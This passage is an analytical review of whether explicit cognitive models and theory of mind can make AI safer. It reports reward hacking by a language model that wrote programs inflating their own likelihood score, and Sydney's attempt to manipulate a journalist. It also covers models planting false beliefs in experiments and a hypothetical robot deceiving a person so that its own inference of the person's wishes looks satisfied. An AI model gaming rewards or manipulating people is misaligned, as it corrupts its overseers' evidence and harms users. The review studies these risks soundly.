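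Programs may also become harder to read as they grow. A learned program with thousands of unlabeled variables could be as hard to follow as a neural network. Language models tend to give variables English names, but a variable called "wet" might track whether the floor is shiny. The rock-paper-scissors study gave up some accuracy for clarity by analyzing the simplest programs that fit well instead of the best-fitting ones. Readable programs for a household robot would probably require giving up more.

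### Does thinking need explicit symbols?

Neural networks might reach the same abilities without anyone writing symbols into them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, turned games into compact rules in its own shorthand. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found implicit symbolic structure in a wide range of networks. It concludes that networks implement symbol systems only approximately, and it rejects the view that networks' success makes symbols unnecessary for explaining thought. It also cites Griffiths and colleagues' *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) for the point that symbols matter in how such networks are trained.

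These findings weaken the argument that AI needs explicit symbols to become capable. They weaken the safety argument less, because a computer runs an explicit program exactly as written, whereas a network may depart from its approximate symbols in just the unusual case an inspector cares about. But if networks already contain this approximate structure, researchers might learn to read it in the AI systems people use, which would take less work than building a new kind.

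*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* also builds on today's foundation models. In its design, some networks predict what will happen next and others choose actions. Both kinds are layered, so the system can break a large task, such as going to the store, into smaller ones. The system stores important episodes in a memory it can write to. The prediction networks receive a copy of each chosen action, so the system can compare what it expected with what happened.

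That comparison could help with the oil. A robot that expected its foot to grip would register an error when the foot slid, even with no concept of oil. But it would register the error only after stepping in the oil, and the error would not identify the cause. A probabilistic program with a variable for grip could make the same comparison, so the two approaches are compatible. However, the parts in this design are still neural networks, and the article is a perspective piece that offers no test of the complete system. The article's claim that the design is interpretable therefore has less support than the chapter's claim.

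### Are the risks independent?

The contributors describe the risks they list (data, computing power and the programming language) as mostly independent, with "standard mitigations". They compare building the language to building PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. If the risks are independent, separate teams could work on them, and problems in one area would not affect the others. But errors can pass between the foundation models, which is evidence against independence, and recent experiments have found closer links between the language and the models.

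In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write PyMC programs that explain three yes-or-no observations. The reward was each program's marginal likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed data after averaging over its unknown quantities. Three yes-or-no observations have eight possible outcomes, and the probabilities a valid program assigns to them must add up to 1. In both training runs, the model learned within a few steps to write programs that broke this rule, which can be done, for example, by adding a bonus to the program's own score. The programs' scores rose, but they didn't explain the data any better.

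The chapter suggests training the cognitive foundation model to maximize this same quantity. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a suitably restricted language prevents this kind of cheating, and their checker for PyMC rejected all 20 examples of it they had collected while accepting a legitimate program. But this remedy requires changing the language, so the language's designers have to know how others will train the model that writes programs in it.

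Wong and colleagues had similar problems with their programming language and inference speed. Their system could not properly represent an injury that affects all later matches until they supplied code for the order of events. Slow inference also limited how many times they could run each program, and they halved the number for the most complex experiment. A weak language or slow inference therefore limits the cognitive model, no matter how good its training data are.

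The engineering difficulty is probably shrinking. Tenenbaum expects that within two years, AI coding tools will let researchers write the kind of Bayesian model that used to take weeks in a day or less. Faster coding wouldn't necessarily make the programs more complete, though. The chapter's list of difficulties doesn't include the risk that a program omits something important, and the chapter gives no standard mitigation for it.

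## Inferring what people want, and whether that makes an AI safe

To follow people's instructions well, a robot needs some idea of what they want, which it doesn't need to cross a wet kitchen floor. Mineault and colleagues refer readers to the cognitive-architecture chapter for this ability, called theory of mind, but the chapter never uses the term. It does mention "basic social biases", and it lists pragmatic language understanding (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) among the modules a mind needs. It also calls for a programming language in which one piece of reasoning can contain another. A programmer could then put a model of how someone chooses inside a second program that infers the person's goal from their choice.

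This brevity is odd, because Julian Jara-Ettinger, one of the chapter's contributors, co-wrote a 2017 paper with Tenenbaum and two others on this kind of inference.

In his essay for The Transmitter, Mineault links safety to people's ability to understand intent and interpret ambiguous instructions in context, which he attributes to theory of mind, pragmatic reasoning and a grasp of social norms. An AI with the same abilities would be better at doing what people mean. If asked to clear the table, for example, it would take away the plates and leave a half-finished jigsaw. Researchers still have a poor understanding of how people simulate other minds. The roadmap suggests studying this by recording brain activity during games that depend on the skill, such as Diplomacy, Hanabi and poker.

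### How inverse planning works

Cognitive scientists do have a mathematical account of part of the skill. Inverse planning infers a person's goal by asking which goals would make their actions sensible. It uses the same rule as the wet-floor program, with a goal in place of the wet floor:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1. P(action | goal) requires a theory of how people choose. A common one makes better options more likely, but not certain:

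P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility)

Utility is the value of the outcome to someone with that goal, minus the downsides of getting it. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and below 0 they tend to pick the worse option.

Suppose a kitchen has tea on both shelves but coffee only on the far one. Getting the drink they want adds 3 to a person's utility, walking to the far shelf subtracts 2, and walking to the near one subtracts 1. For someone who wants coffee, the far shelf has a utility of 3 − 2 = 1 and the near shelf 0 − 1 = −1. For someone who wants tea, the far shelf also has a utility of 1, but the near shelf has 3 − 1 = 2. Before seeing anything, the robot considers the two goals equally likely. It then sees the person walk to the far shelf.

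| β | Chance that a coffee drinker goes to the far shelf | Chance that a tea drinker goes to the far shelf | Resulting probability that the person wants coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | nearly 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The prior also matters. If the robot knows that this person has coffee only one time in five, the figure for β = 1 falls from 0.77 to 0.45. The robot can learn the prior by counting how often the person has coffee. Learning β is harder, because the robot has to know what someone wanted before it can tell whether they chose well.

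### Explicit models against language models

Researchers used to write such models by hand for each kind of situation. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated this work with the language model GPT-4o. In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The test question is whether she believes the roses are fresh.

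AutoToM began with a small model containing the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed. This gave a probability of 0.50, since it was unclear whether she had seen the damage. The system then added her action and her goal. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew a monkey had chewed. GPT-4o proposed the possibilities and estimated the individual probabilities, and AutoToM combined them using Bayesian arithmetic.

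Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 65.8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. On the set that includes Kavya's story, AutoToM scored 86.9% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86.3%. AutoToM's lead over GPT-4o was largest on a set with exceptionally long contexts (75.5% to 44.0%), which suggests that explicit structure helps most when there is a lot to keep track of.

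Explicit structure may help less as language models improve. Paper Notes' *AutoToM*, a summary of a later version, gives averages of 82.4% for AutoToM and 73.9% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. That lead is about half of AutoToM's lead over GPT-4o. Neither comparison includes a model from 2026, so they don't establish that explicit structure still improves accuracy.

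More reasoning is not a dependable substitute, though. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than similar models not trained to reason. Making o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. On one test, DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests it had been matching answers instead of working out who believed what. The models tested are now old.

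The other possible advantage is that people can inspect an explicit model. With AutoToM, they can see which goals it considered and the probability it assigned to each. But the probabilities come from GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can misjudge them or fail to recognize that a variable matters.

AutoToM can also stop looking too soon, because a model can become more certain by leaving out the right answer. AutoToM scores each model by how certain the answer is, minus a small penalty for complexity, and accepts the first model that passes a threshold. If the person in the kitchen went to the far shelf for sugar, a model with only coffee and tea would still give coffee a probability of 0.77, which is certain enough to stop under the threshold in Kavya's example.

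### Acting on what others know

These tests mostly consist of questions about characters in a story, whereas a household robot has to act. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of AI agents in a simulated house, where each agent has different information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table in a room its partner can't enter, and the partner has to confirm that the bowl is there. The first agent must realize that its partner doesn't know and tell it. The researchers kept only tasks that the agents could complete when they all had full information, so failures should reflect trouble with missing knowledge rather than an inability to do the task itself.

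On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Yet they correctly answered 45% of questions about what other agents knew.

The zero is partly due to how the team made the hard tasks. An AI agent wrote them using earlier tasks as examples, and models had failed 90% of those examples. On the standard half, the gap between knowing and acting was sometimes reversed. Gemini-Pro, for example, completed 39% of tasks per attempt but answered only 28% of the questions correctly. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, and later ones may do better. Still, the results are a reason not to treat correct answers about people's wishes as evidence that an AI will act on those wishes. Inverse planning has the same limit, because it produces a probability and another part of the system must decide what to do.

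### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the row for β = −1 points to a general problem, even though hardly anyone reliably picks the worse option.

A person who wants coffee, dislikes walking and has a β of 1 behaves exactly like someone with the opposite preferences and a β of −1, for whom coffee is worth −3 and walking is a pleasure. The two minus signs cancel when β multiplies utility, so watching them for longer, in this kitchen or any other, will never tell them apart.

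Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, plus a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all their biases. Even an observer who could predict everything the person will do could not rule out any reward function, because some planner would turn it into the same behavior. However an AI acts on what it has inferred, its shortfall under at least one of those reward functions would be at least half the worst possible.

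They prove that the natural remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails when simplicity is measured in any reasonable programming language, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to act this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do at each moment. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. They also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, since it has to specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

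Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational. An AI would need these assumptions too, and an explicit cognitive architecture seems a good place to write them down.

Resource rationality, the theory behind the cognitive-architecture chapter, could supply some of them. It rules out the reversed coffee drinker, because limited time or computation wouldn't make someone reliably choose the worse option. Armstrong and Mindermann call this approach "extremely difficult" in practice. They also object that explaining biases as optimal for our ancestors assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. That objection applies only to evolutionary versions of the theory, but every version is hard to apply. For example, if someone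 takes tea from the near shelf, resource rationality allows both that they prefer tea and that they want coffee but decided looking for it wasn't worth the effort.

In their chapter on the brain's loss functions, Mineault and colleagues admit that inferring rewards from behavior is ill-posed and depends on assumptions about rationality. They suggest adding brain data. Dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse, so an unexpectedly full jar of coffee should increase firing in someone who loves coffee and decrease it in someone who hates coffee but acts against that preference.

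That would break the tie, but only by assuming that dopamine reveals what a person wants in the sense that matters. The roadmap gives a reason to doubt this, noting that the brain's reward for food never completely saturates, which some researchers blame for obesity. A robot that served whatever produced the strongest signal would keep bringing cake to someone who is trying to eat less. Brain data would replace one normative assumption with another, perhaps a better one. The roadmap also says that researchers have barely explored the combination, and that current methods for inferring rewards work only in small, simplified settings.

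### Knowing what someone wants and caring about it

Mineault's essay in The Transmitter opens with Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot that in 2023 told the journalist Kevin Roose it loved him and tried to convince him to leave his wife. With better theory of mind, Sydney might have worked out that Roose didn't want this, but it would also have needed a reason to stop.

Designers could make the AI's goal whatever it infers the person wants. This is a serious proposal and much of the reason for inferring rewards. But any mistake in the inference would then become a mistake in the AI's goals, and even an AI that inferred perfectly would be committed to helping people who want to do harm.

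Byrnes starts instead by asking why people care about each other. As Mineault and colleagues summarize his theory, about 96% of the brain learns from scratch during a person's life. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "steering subsystem" that genes largely fix in advance and that sends the learning part its rewards. Kindness and moral feeling would then come from a fairly small set of innate drives, and Byrnes gives top priority to identifying them. He believes neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards and practically none on what determines the rewards.

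Byrnes thinks that what an adult brain has learned is too complicated to decipher directly, and would instead study the learning rules and drives that produced it. This conflicts with the cognitive-architecture chapter, which proposes fitting models to what people do across many tasks. If Byrnes is right, the chapter's method might still capture object permanence, but would be a poor way to find the source of human concern for others.

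The roadmap doesn't discuss this disagreement. It calls Byrnes's work a "valuable synthesis" but doesn't evaluate it separately because the work overlaps with other proposals. It describes overlap only with the chapters on loss functions and evolution, so it never compares his priorities with those of the cognitive-architecture chapter. It does agree that the brain's rewards for affection, parental care and social recognition are poorly understood.

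Byrnes's case has weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges. He lists checking his own claims about the brain as an open problem, and would throw out the whole argument if they turned out to be wrong. Even if an AI had the right drives and cared about people, it would still have to work out what is good for them. Byrnes asks whether it would be "helpful" to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god, and answers that it depends on what one means by the word.

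An AI therefore needs both abilities, but Byrnes seems right that caring about people matters more for safety than reading them accurately. An AI that cares about people has a reason to accept correction when it misreads them, which an uncaring AI lacks even if it reads them perfectly.

### The same skill in the service of manipulation

An AI that can work out what people believe may also be able to change those beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can do this without persuading them in conversation. The models controlled what each character saw by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, a model could give a character a false belief about where a clock was by letting the character see it go into a cupboard, sending the character out and then moving the clock.

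GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks. It was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, although its results depended more than theirs on the story's setting, such as a hospital or a hotel. These tasks let one model direct everyone, which may be why GPT-5 did so much better than the teams in the simulated house.

People and models were both better at producing true beliefs in others than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this "a positive signal for alignment efforts", which seems too generous. The models were following instructions, and producing a false belief is harder because it requires hiding something. The gap therefore reflects difficulty rather than reluctance to deceive, and a more skillful model could close it.

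This matters for an AI that learns from behavior, as the kitchen example shows. Suppose the robot would rather serve tea, and leaves an empty coffee jar where the person will see it. The person now believes there is no coffee on the far shelf. If they want coffee and have a β of 1, their chance of walking to that shelf falls from 0.88 to 0.27. An observer who doesn't know about the trick sees them go to the near shelf and infers, with a probability of 0.86, that they wanted tea, so the deception has produced evidence that the person got what they wanted.

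AI can also influence people without special insight into their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage came from the quantity of information, so it is not evidence of superior theory of mind. But it suggests that an AI built without theory of mind could still be very persuasive, which weakens the case for leaving theory of mind out.

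An explicit model of the person might also help catch manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI may be manipulating people when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. The empty jar fits, because the person settles for tea although coffee is a few steps away. If the robot's model of the person were a readable program, an inspector could run it with and without the jar and see the choice change. This is probably the best safety argument for writing theory of mind as a program. The argument holds only if the program describes the person's wants correctly, which behavior alone can't establish, and if the robot has no other, hidden way of predicting what people will do.
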